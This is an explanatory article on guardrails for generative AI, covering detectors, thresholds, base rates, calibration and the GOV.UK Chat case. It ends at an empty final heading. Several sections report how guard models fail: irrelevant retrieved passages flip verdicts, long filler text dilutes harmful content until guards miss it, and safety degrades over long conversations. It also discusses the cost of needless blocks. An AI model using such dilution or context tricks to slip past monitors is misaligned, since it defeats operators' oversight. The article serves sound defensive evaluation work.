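# Guardrails for generative AI when acceptable output depends on context: rules, thresholds and moving baselines

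## What is a guardrail, and what is its baseline?

A guardrail is a check on a generative AI model, a system that writes text or makes images on request. The guardrail sits outside the model and inspects what goes in or what comes out. It may let the text through, change it, flag it or stop it. Some writers use the word much more broadly. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, also count clean training data and access controls as guardrails. The narrower sense refers to the point where software accepts or rejects a particular piece of text.

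A guardrail accepts or rejects content by comparing it with a baseline, which may be a written rule, a cut-off score or a record of normal behaviour. The right baseline depends heavily on who is asking and why.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives health information to both the public and the hospital's nurses. A parent and a nurse on a children's ward both ask how much paracetamol a feverish toddler can have. A reply that works out the dose from body weight is routine for the nurse. The parent may be guessing at the child's weight, so the hospital would rather the chatbot pointed to the packet and a pharmacist. A baseline is dynamic if it distinguishes between these two cases, or if the hospital revises it as new data arrive.

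### From question to reply

The first check runs before the model writes anything, and looks for material that the operator does not want the model to receive, such as a patient's phone number. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, has such a check. According to the Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, the software searches each question for anything in the format of an email address, phone number or payment card number. If it finds one, it rejects the whole question and tells the user.

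If the question passes, the model writes a reply, which GOV.UK Chat bases on passages of official guidance. For the output check, a second call to a language model reviews the finished reply for tone, quality and any advice it should not contain, and the user sees the reply only if it passes. These steps take time. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the pilots. The team would like to show each answer as the model writes it, but some of the guardrails would need a redesign first, because a check on the finished reply would run after the user had already read part of it.

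How to detect a suspect reply and what to do with it are separate choices. Blocking is the bluntest option. Redaction removes only the offending part. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025), from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a "Mask" setting that replaces personal details with a tag and lets the rest through. Flagging changes nothing for the user but records the reply for someone to review later. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers a "detect mode" that works this way, so that operators can study false alarms before they affect users.

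The guardrail can also hand the conversation to a person. GOV.UK Chat does not yet do this, though Government Digital Service staff are working on a handover to departmental advisers. This option matters more for the health chatbot. If a parent writes that the toddler is hard to wake, the hospital may want a nurse to take over regardless of any detector's score. That would be a hard rule, a deterministic condition that no score, context or user setting can override.

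### Detectors, and an early programmable system

The search for card numbers is a pattern match, the simplest kind of detector. It is quick and anyone can inspect it, but it ignores meaning. The Government Digital Service treats sixteen digits in a row as reliable evidence of a payment card, but a sixteen-digit reference number also matches. Pattern matching also misses a phone number spelled out in words.

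A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a score. OpenAI's free moderation model takes text or images and returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* suggests using the scores for routing and human-review queues, and warns that a refusal can itself trigger a flag.

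A guard model is any model that judges whether text breaks a policy, the written rules for a given deployment. A classifier like OpenAI's qualifies, but many newer guard models are language models themselves. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, prints "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for local languages, recovers a score from the probability the model assigned to that word, so a "safe" with probability 0.97 becomes an "unsafe" score of about 0.03. Some guard models, such as the one described in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), read the operator's own policy at the time of the check.

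Operators usually combine several detectors. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for AI agents, lists NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA released in 2023, among the toolkits for doing this. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers write their rules in a small language called Colang. When a message arrives, the model first turns it into a short standard description, such as "ask about a dose". The software then takes the next step from a developer-written script that matches the description, or lets the model propose a step if no script matches. Finally, the model writes the reply.

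Developers can add further checks on either side. One asks a language model to answer yes or no to a question about the finished reply: "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" That question is the whole baseline, and it is the same for a parent and a nurse.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the input and output checks on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. With both checks, a system running on GPT-3.5 blocked close to 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the helpful ones. Without them, it blocked 93% of the harmful requests. The harmful requests were the ones rated most harmful in their source, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases. The three-step process also cost about three times as much as an ordinary reply and took about three times as long, because each step has to wait for the one before.

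### Three meanings of "baseline"

People who work on guardrails use "baseline" to mean three different things, so they often misunderstand each other when they argue about whether a baseline should adapt.

A written rule describes in words what is acceptable. The health chatbot's policy might include the line "Do not work out a dose from body weight." A fixed version applies to everyone until somebody edits it. A dynamic version could add "unless the user has signed in as a nurse", or the operator could supply different rules for each ward.

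A detector gives each reply a score, and the guardrail acts when the score passes a set number, called the threshold. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, an instruction page for NeMo Guardrails, has an example in which the software refuses if OpenAI's classifier raises its overall flag, and also checks whether the violence score exceeds 0.5. The hospital could keep 0.5 for everybody. It could also set a higher threshold for nurses, whose ordinary questions about wounds and overdoses may score high, or recompute the threshold every month from newly labelled replies.

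A statistical record describes what the system usually does. Suppose the guardrail blocked about 1.1% of the health chatbot's replies on a typical day last month, and today it has blocked 3%. Something has changed, perhaps the users, the model or the detector. The record doesn't show whether any one reply was acceptable, and a chatbot that has been giving bad advice since launch will look normal by this standard. The stretch of past data that defines normal is called the reference window. The fixed version always uses the same window, for instance the first month of service, while the dynamic version moves it forward so that it always covers the last thirty days.

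The three do not always change together. A threshold of 0.5 stays at 0.5 when the operator installs a new model, but the scores may shift, so the same threshold may enforce a different standard. This is one form of drift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies it in small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The paper counts a guardrail as damaged if an update at least doubles or at least halves its rate of false alarms.

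### Why most blocks can be wrong

A guardrail's recall is the share of unacceptable outputs that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. A user or reviewer would probably first ask what share of its blocks are right. Calculating that requires both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that break the policy.

Suppose the health chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies a day and 0.1% of them break its policy. Its guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

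| | Breaks the policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 8% of the blocks are right. Acceptable replies outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. In general, with base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of blocks that are right, known as precision, is

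$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half the blocks to be right at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Balanced test sets hide this. In the test of NeMo Guardrails, where half the requests were harmful, the system blocked 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones, so about 98% of its blocks were right. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the same rates would mean that about 5% of blocks were right. Software that detects fabricated citations in scientific papers has the same problem. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such software, only 4% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be right if 2% of references were fake.

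The rates also depend on the kind of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases. In a test on instructions that attackers had planted for AI agents to read, it flagged only 54% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable cases. A hospital that saw only the first pair of figures on a data sheet would learn little about how the detector handles dosing advice.

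As Krantz and Jonker note, a lower threshold catches more risks but over-flags safe text, while a higher one lets more risks through. How to weigh these errors depends on the harm each does and on what happens after a flag. *TWGuard* uses the false-positive rate as its measure of usefulness because false positives had put users off and raised maintenance costs in field deployment. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) treats precision and recall separately because a false block wastes a reviewer's effort, while a miss lets a real violation out. If the health chatbot's guardrail only wrote its 10,890 daily hits to a log, 8% precision might be tolerable. If it sent each hit to a nurse who needed a minute to read it, the hospital's nurses would spend about 180 hours a day reading them.

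Better detectors improve the trade-off between blocking permitted text and passing forbidden text, but for some policies no detector can eliminate both errors. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* for a model that can produce any finite text. A guard that made neither error would be a procedure for deciding whether any text breaks the policy. Such a guard is possible for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule that forbids every false statement of arithmetic, because no procedure can correctly judge all such statements.

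The theorem matters less in practice than its title suggests. It sets no minimum for the average error rate, and exact enforcement is possible in principle once outputs have a maximum length. Amer and colleagues' advice is still sound. They recommend that the people who write a policy put a number on the mistakes they will accept, describe the users and attackers that the number assumes, and name someone to investigate failures. For example, instead of hoping that a system never gives a wrong dose, a hospital can test whether its guardrail misses at most one dosing error in ten on questions from signed-in nurses.

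### How GOV.UK Chat got its output guardrail

Few organisations publish their reasons for choosing a guardrail, but the GOV.UK Chat team has. Its first experiment, described in the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), already had safeguards to stop users from submitting personal data, and the team added an output check later. According to the project's decision record, *Output guardrails* (9 July 2024), testers trying to provoke bad answers had exposed several problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording its instructions to the model.

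The team weighed three designs. The first was a separate model call for each rule, which would be transparent and flexible but slow and expensive, and might run into the supplier's rate limits. The second was a single call containing all the rules, which would be cheaper and faster but harder to inspect, and prone to fail because the prompt was so complex. The third was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, in this case on synthetic examples. The team expected this option to be accurate, but it would need a large training set and repeated retraining.

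The team chose the single call, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. *Output guardrails* reports that tests had shown good accuracy but gives no figures. Because the team dropped the fine-tuned model, it would never have an evidence-based comparison of the two options. When a reply failed, users would see one general message that didn't name the rule.

In the list of consequences, the team singled out false positives for attention because wrong blocks would restrict what the service could do. It judged misses "acceptable in a closed pilot". This baseline for errors depends on context, since the same miss rate may not be acceptable once anyone can download the app. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) marked the official launch on 14 May 2026. By then, more than 7,800 people had used the chatbot since its quiet release in March.

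The single-call design remains, at least in outline. As of April 2026, the developer page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes an output check that returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules a reply has triggered, for instance "3, 4". This restores some of the transparency that the developers gave up with the 2024 decision. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that automated monitoring of the live service now flags possible problems for human review.

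### Why monitoring differs from one use to the next

Monitoring of this sort has no agreed method yet. The fullest account of why is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, a total of 216, although the text elsewhere gives a total of over 250. Staff took notes but made no recordings, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The report gives a good overview of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often the difficulties arise or how much harm they do.

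One barrier on the map is that monitoring is specific to each use. Some attendees complained that every team computes its metrics by its own logic, so nobody can build a common platform. Another attendee wanted to know who was using a system, "children, elder care, doctors, offices", because the answer "changes the stakes". If a tenth of a day's replies mention overdoses, that could be normal on a hospital ward but alarming in a chatbot for parking permits.

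Generative models are also typically non-deterministic, so the same question can produce different replies. Suppose 2% of the health chatbot's replies to the paracetamol question contain a wrong dose. A tester who asks the question twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no wrong dose. A single odd reply is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed, and a record of normal behaviour has to show how often different kinds of reply occur.

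Rao and colleagues list two open gaps: "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" and the shortage of reliable labels for checking live outputs. The shortage is severe for measuring recall. In the invented example, 100 of the 989,110 replies that passed are bad. If the hospital had experts read a random thousand of the passed replies every day, they would find no bad ones on nine days out of ten.

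## How much does context change the right verdict, and the guardrail's verdict?

Context can change whether an output is acceptable, so a guardrail that passes a weight-based dose for a nurse but stops it for a parent is working properly. Irrelevant context can also change the guardrail's verdict. The health chatbot's guardrail makes an error if it blocks a dangerous reply but passes the same reply once the software attaches an encyclopaedia article about fevers.

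An operator can't tell whether a guardrail's verdicts are right just by seeing them vary with context. The operator also needs a separate standard for the right verdict, which researchers usually get by asking people.

### How people judge the same request in different settings

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs requests that look harmful with descriptions of the setting. The descriptions draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting, such as who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. The Stanford AIMS Lab's data page for the benchmark lists 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe setting. About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations. The study used a power analysis to estimate how many judgements it needed to detect a real difference, whereas earlier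 studies had mostly relied on a majority vote among a few annotators.

The setting clearly influenced people's judgements (p < 0.0001), though the p-value doesn't measure by how much. Because the researchers wrote the settings to be safe or unsafe, the result shows that context can change the right verdict, but not how often it does in ordinary traffic.

Seven language models judged the same combinations, and their agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If people always reversed their verdict between the two versions of a request, a model that ignored the setting would give both the same answer and score exactly 50%, so all seven were probably using the context. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in safe settings, especially among commercial models. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking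 is little help in choosing a model now.

The user's circumstances can matter as much as the setting. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to cut calories moderately is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

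The researchers collected replies to health and finance questions from three leading models of 2025. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users with specific profiles written by people with professional experience in health or finance. GPT-5's health advice averaged 5.1 for the generic user, 5.4 for users with low vulnerability, 4.5 for medium and 3.0 for high. Ratings for the other two models and for financial advice followed much the same pattern. Because a language model did the rating, and the researchers did not formally validate it against human ratings, the experiment mainly shows how much a model's safety ratings change when it is given a user's profile. Clinicians might agree that the advice is less safe for more vulnerable users but disagree about how much less.

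### Disagreement between people and between languages

People's judgements are an imperfect standard because people disagree. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) used kappa to measure annotators' agreement on chatbot replies that may be unsafe in context. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.50 depending on the type of fault, even though the annotators had detailed guidelines and had to pass test questions.

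Shared training may make labels more consistent. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of what workplace AI agents should disclose, annotators who had all completed their employer's privacy training and a further tutorial agreed with the benchmark's labels between 82.5% and 95% of the time. These raw percentages aren't comparable with kappa, because two people who nearly always answer "appropriate" will often agree by chance. Still, a hospital could reasonably expect more consistent labels from its own trained pharmacists than from a crowd.

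A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. If 57% of all crowd workers would call a reply unsafe, a group of 21 would still reach the opposite majority about a quarter of the time. An operator learns very little when a guardrail disagrees with the label on such a reply, so the vote count is worth keeping alongside the label.

Guardrail scores can also vary with language. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad and Nissani, 2026) describes work on chatbots for refugees and asylum seekers at Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by Mozilla. Native speakers scored replies to 120 pairs of scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. The team then turned the recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals and missing disclaimers, into guardrail policies in English and Farsi. In tests, text-only guardrails gave different scores when the same policy was written in the two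 languages. Translating a rule doesn't change what it permits, so this variation is an error. Different scores could be correct if the rules themselves differed, for example because asylum law varies between countries.

One possible cause is that guard models don't understand local expressions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 language models used as safety judges, three of them built for the job. Explaining regional terms and events in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts brought no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models had already learned the terms. For 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, explanations raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06, or about 10%. An operator can use short explanations to keep a guard current with new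 slang, but the explanations may not fix a difference between languages.

### Harmless documents can reverse a verdict

Many chatbots, including GOV.UK Chat, use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the user's question before the model answers. If the guard model also receives those passages, its verdict may change.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers gathered 6,795 harmful requests from seven test sets and used a keyword search to find the five English Wikipedia passages that best matched each one. Five guards judged each request alone and then with the passages. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models with instructions to act as guards. The researchers counted a flip whenever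 a guard's two verdicts differed. To test output checks, they had eight language models write 54,179 replies. The guards judged each question and reply twice, once without the passages and once with them.

On average, the passages flipped 10.9% of the verdicts on requests and 8.4% of those on replies. Rates for individual guards ranged from 3% to 24% on requests and from 5% to 15% on replies. Llama Guard 4 flipped most often on requests, but least often of the three Llama Guards on replies. Operators therefore have to test a guard on replies to know how it handles them.

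A flip can correct a mistake, but the requests were all harmful, and 72% of the flips on them turned a right verdict into a wrong one. For replies, the researchers labelled 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. Some of these labels are debatable, since a reply about a poison may look more acceptable beside an encyclopaedia passage containing the same facts. The sample is also small, with 30 flips per guard, and the share for the worse ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4.

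Wikipedia passages seem to push a guard towards "safe" whatever the request, an effect like raising the threshold without anyone deciding to. When the test was repeated on 1,569 harmless requests, drawn from test sets designed to provoke needless refusals, about 14% of the input verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were for the worse.

Adding more passages flipped only modestly more verdicts. With gpt-oss-20b, the least steady guard on replies, one passage flipped 12.4% of verdicts and eight flipped 15.5%. For the other guards, adding passages raised the rate on replies by at most 1.5 points. For four of the five guards, five random passages flipped fewer verdicts on replies than five relevant ones, but the difference was only 1.4 to 2.6 points. She and colleagues conclude that a single harmless and irrelevant document is enough to degrade a guard. That inference is plausible,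 but they tested random passages only in groups of five, and the single passages they tested were all relevant.

The researchers tested two remedies. The first was more time to reason, which cut gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. The smaller gpt-oss-20b ran out of room while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. The second was to tell the guards to ignore the retrieved passages. This reduced flips on replies for all five guards and on requests for three, but for four of them it increased the share of request flips that were for the worse. The simplest fix is not to show the guard the passages, which works only if it doesn't need them to check the reply.

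Alloula and colleagues reported a more reassuring result in 2026. When they shuffled their explanations so that each prompt came with one meant for another prompt, the judges' overall performance barely changed. The two studies are compatible, because an explanation of a slang term is much shorter than five passages of at least 1,000 characters each, and because an overall score can stay about the same while individual verdicts flip in both directions. To detect flips, an operator has to compare verdicts case by case.

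### Longer inputs hide harmful text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), the nearest thing to a replication on newer guard models, tests only the effect of length. It placed short harmful or harmless texts inside Wikipedia filler, screened to remove anything a guard might flag, with total lengths from about 250 to about 32,000 words. Across 15 guard configurations, recall fell by 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of harmless texts that the guards correctly passed hardly changed on average.

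| Recall of harmful text (%) | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84 | 82 | 81 | 69 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92 | 89 | 87 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict setting) | 88 | 85 | 80 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 | 38 | 26 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56 | 25 | 9 | 7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 0 |

On short texts, WildGuard has slightly better recall than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a buyer who tested only short texts might choose it. But at 4,000 words, WildGuard misses six out of seven harmful texts.

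Chen and colleagues then repeated the harmful text until it filled the whole input, which added length without diluting the harmful text. Recall fell by only 18 points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points when the added text was filler. Most of the loss therefore comes from the shrinking share of harmful text. Measurements inside six of the guards support this explanation. Their final decision step gave the harmful text a third to a fifth as much weight in the longest inputs as in the shortest.

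This seems to contradict She and colleagues, who found that extra passages made little difference. But their inputs were much shorter, with at most ten passages. They also put the user's request under its own label, whereas Chen and colleagues placed the harmful text anywhere in the input without marking it. An operator can follow She and colleagues by clearly labelling the part of the input the guard should judge.

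Another remedy is to check a long text in pieces, so that a harmful sentence makes up a larger share of the piece that contains it. With settings adjusted to the length of the text, this improved the average result for six guards by 22% across five test sets. But a piece may lack the context needed to judge it. If a parent mentions a child's liver disease on page one and the chatbot recommends paracetamol on page nine, a guard that checks the pages separately may pass both.

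### Long conversations

The meaning of a message can depend on something said an hour earlier in the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could be less reliable in long exchanges. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many more messages, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. Since this weakness is in the model, an outside check becomes more valuable. But OpenAI also reported that its guardrail classifier sometimes underestimated how severe content was and let it through, so the company was adjusting the thresholds.

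The following week, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that replies falling short of the behaviour it wanted had dropped by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* also cites OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations.

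OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) later gave more detailed results. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These are relative gains, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A rate already above 95% could not rise by half, which suggests that the 2026 tests used harder cases or a different scoring method. OpenAI made progress on each test, but the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

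Researchers outside OpenAI have also seen the problem in ordinary use. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) selects real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection in which the first reply meets the requirements but a later one breaks one. These conversations are only two to five exchanges long, so even short conversations can contain a lapse. The decline can be steep under deliberate pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports safe-response rates as low as 15% in longer conversations, and *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) also measured much more harm over several turns than in one.

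A check applied to one message at a time cannot catch some of these failures. Suppose a parent tells the health chatbot that their toddler has had a cold remedy containing paracetamol. Six messages later, the parent asks whether a normal dose of paracetamol is all right before bed, and the chatbot says yes. The last question and answer look harmless on their own, but the earlier message shows that the child could get a double dose.

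The chance of a wrong block also grows with the length of a conversation. With a false-positive rate of 1% per reply, a guardrail has about a 40% chance of wrongly blocking at least one of 50 acceptable replies, assuming the errors are independent. A hospital might accept a 1% rate for single questions but not for a patient who talks to the chatbot every evening.

Some guards accept a whole conversation but judge only part of it. According to *LLaVAShield* (2025), each call to Llama Guard 4 assesses only the speaker of the final turn, so the researchers had to run it twice to cover both the user and the assistant. Guards also differ greatly in how well they use the history. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared them on human-written conversations using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad conversation gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen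 good one. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, where guessing would score 0.5.

### What to show a guardrail, and what it costs

A guardrail can't take account of a fact it never receives. For *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), Choi and Kwon wrote 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful. In one, a program is writing heavily to a company's file server at the time of a scheduled archiving job, and the cautious choice is to log the activity and wait for staff. Then a monitor shows that the program has altered more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds, in a pattern typical of an attack, and waiting becomes dangerous.

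Three guards that received only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices. They were a pattern match, Llama Guard 4 and a language model with a fixed policy. A language model that also received the current state of the system caught all 24 and blocked none of the correct actions. Choi and Kwon treat this perfect score as an upper bound, because they gave the guard the fact that decided each case, and a deployed guard would have to find that fact among many others. The failure of the first three guards is the more useful result. A better model given only the action would not have helped, since "log it and wait" is reasonable in most circumstances.

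Information about the user is harder to obtain. Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the details people would include when asking for advice are enough. They added details that users said they would disclose and, separately, details that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither closed the gap between the ratings for a generic user and those for a specific one. For the health chatbot, the remaining option is to draw on the patient's record, which means sending medical data to one more piece of software.

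The source of the information matters too, because anyone can type "I am a nurse". Choi and Kwon asked seven models to choose actions in 351 scenarios where a new fact made the usual safe choice harmful. On average, the models still made the old choice 25% of the time. That rate fell to 22.5% when the new fact was labeled verified in the instructions and rose to 44% when it was labeled unverified. The test covered models making decisions, not guardrails, but it suggests that the operator's system should send the guardrail facts such as "signed in with a staff account" in a field separate from the chat.

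Some replies can't be judged without looking something up, such as whether a charity exists or a law is still in force. At a conference in Montreal in June 2026, Pakzad and Nissani had 35 participants compare guards with and without tools such as web search. The two kinds of guard agreed 90% of the time. In one case, a search confirmed the claims in an asylum reply and raised its score. In another, a search exposed an error that the guard without tools had missed, and the verdict dropped from pass to borderline. The 90% is hard to interpret because participants chose their own scenarios, and because one of the models, GPT-5 Nano, averaged only 0.2 tool calls per run, too few to change many verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1.

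Each addition makes the guardrail slower and more expensive to run, especially conversation history. If a guardrail rechecks the whole transcript after every exchange, over 50 exchanges of equal length it processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 exchanges' worth of text, compared with 50 if it checked each exchange once. Storing earlier computations can reduce the expense, but whatever the guardrail is looking for still makes up a smaller share of the longer input.

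OpenAI now has a model write short factual notes when a ChatGPT conversation shows signs of serious risk. It keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises in a later conversation. With these updates, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead ChatGPT to treat a later, harmless question as a warning sign, and the user would have no obvious way of knowing why.

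## How is a threshold chosen, and what does it guarantee?

An operator can choose a threshold by weighting each kind of mistake by how bad it is, or by limiting how often acceptable outputs are blocked. The first method works only if the detector's scores behave like probabilities. The second needs a good sample of acceptable outputs, and it gives a mathematical guarantee on the rate of wrong blocks. That guarantee doesn't cover harmful text that gets through, and it can fail when the outputs change.

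### Choosing by cost

Suppose a detector gives each reply an accurate probability $p$ of breaking the policy. If a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a wrong block costs $C_{\text{block}}$, passing the reply has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

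Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold from the principle of taking the action with the lowest expected cost. If the hospital thinks a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The guardrail would be right to block replies just above the threshold, even though most of them would be fine. Elkan notes that a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to security alerts and adds a rule that escalates very uncertain alerts just below the threshold.

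The operator has to measure every cost from the same starting point, which is easy to get wrong. Elkan gives the example of a well-known bank loan dataset, whose cost table lists a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one. The bank's cash is the same in both cases, so the two entries should be equal.

Besides allowing or blocking an output, many guardrails can send it to a person. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was correct, and sent the doubtful verdicts to human reviewers. They priced a review by the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and an undetected error by the business a company would lose when customers left. By these estimates, a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error. If reviewers never make mistakes, a review is therefore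 worth its cost when the verdict has more than about a 64% chance of being wrong.

Their printed formula gives a different answer. It adds the full cost of an error when the system misses it and also subtracts that cost when a reviewer catches it. This double counting halves the break-even point to 32%, and it looks like the mistake Elkan warned about. The comparison between methods may still hold, since Bachar and colleagues report that the rankings stayed the same when they varied the cost ratio, but an operator shouldn't reuse the cut-off. The hospital would also need to value errors differently, because lost business doesn't include the harm to the child.

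### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost formula works only if a score of 0.02 means that about 2% of replies with that score break the policy. Raw scores often don't meet this condition. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found that all six were overconfident.

The usual way to correct miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of each score, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a number $T$ fitted on labelled examples. Hu's fitted values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At $T = 9$, a raw score of 0.01 becomes 0.375, so a guardrail with a 2% threshold would pass a reply with that score before scaling and block it afterwards. A guardrail that blocks at 0.5 would make the same decisions as before, because a score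 of 0.5 has log odds of zero, which dividing by $T$ doesn't change.

Scores also need correcting for the base rate. Half of Hu's items were harmful, whereas only 0.1% of the health chatbot's replies break its policy. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds of each score by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. A score of 0.9 on data where half the items are harmful becomes a probability of about 0.9%, and the hospital's 2% threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.95. The correction assumes that bad replies have become rarer but otherwise look the same.

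An operator who skips these steps can end up with a guardrail that does more harm than good. Hu gives the average cost per item as

$$R = (1-\pi) f + \pi \lambda m$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, $f$ the false-positive rate, $m$ the miss rate and $\lambda$ the cost of a miss relative to a wrong block. With $\pi = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 50$, a guardrail that blocks nothing costs 0.05 per reply. The cheapest of the nine general-purpose models in Hu's results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones, for a cost of about 0.07. On those figures, the hospital would do better with no guardrail than with any of the nine at its default setting. The figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, since some of Hu's harmless items came from a benchmark designed to provoke false alarms.

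Temperature scaling corrects the detector's probabilities but leaves its verdicts in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't help with choosing which outputs to send to reviewers. When Hu removed the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. For OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute, the error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%. Reviewers are most useful when the detector's low-confidence verdicts tend to be the wrong ones.

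### Choosing by a target false-positive rate

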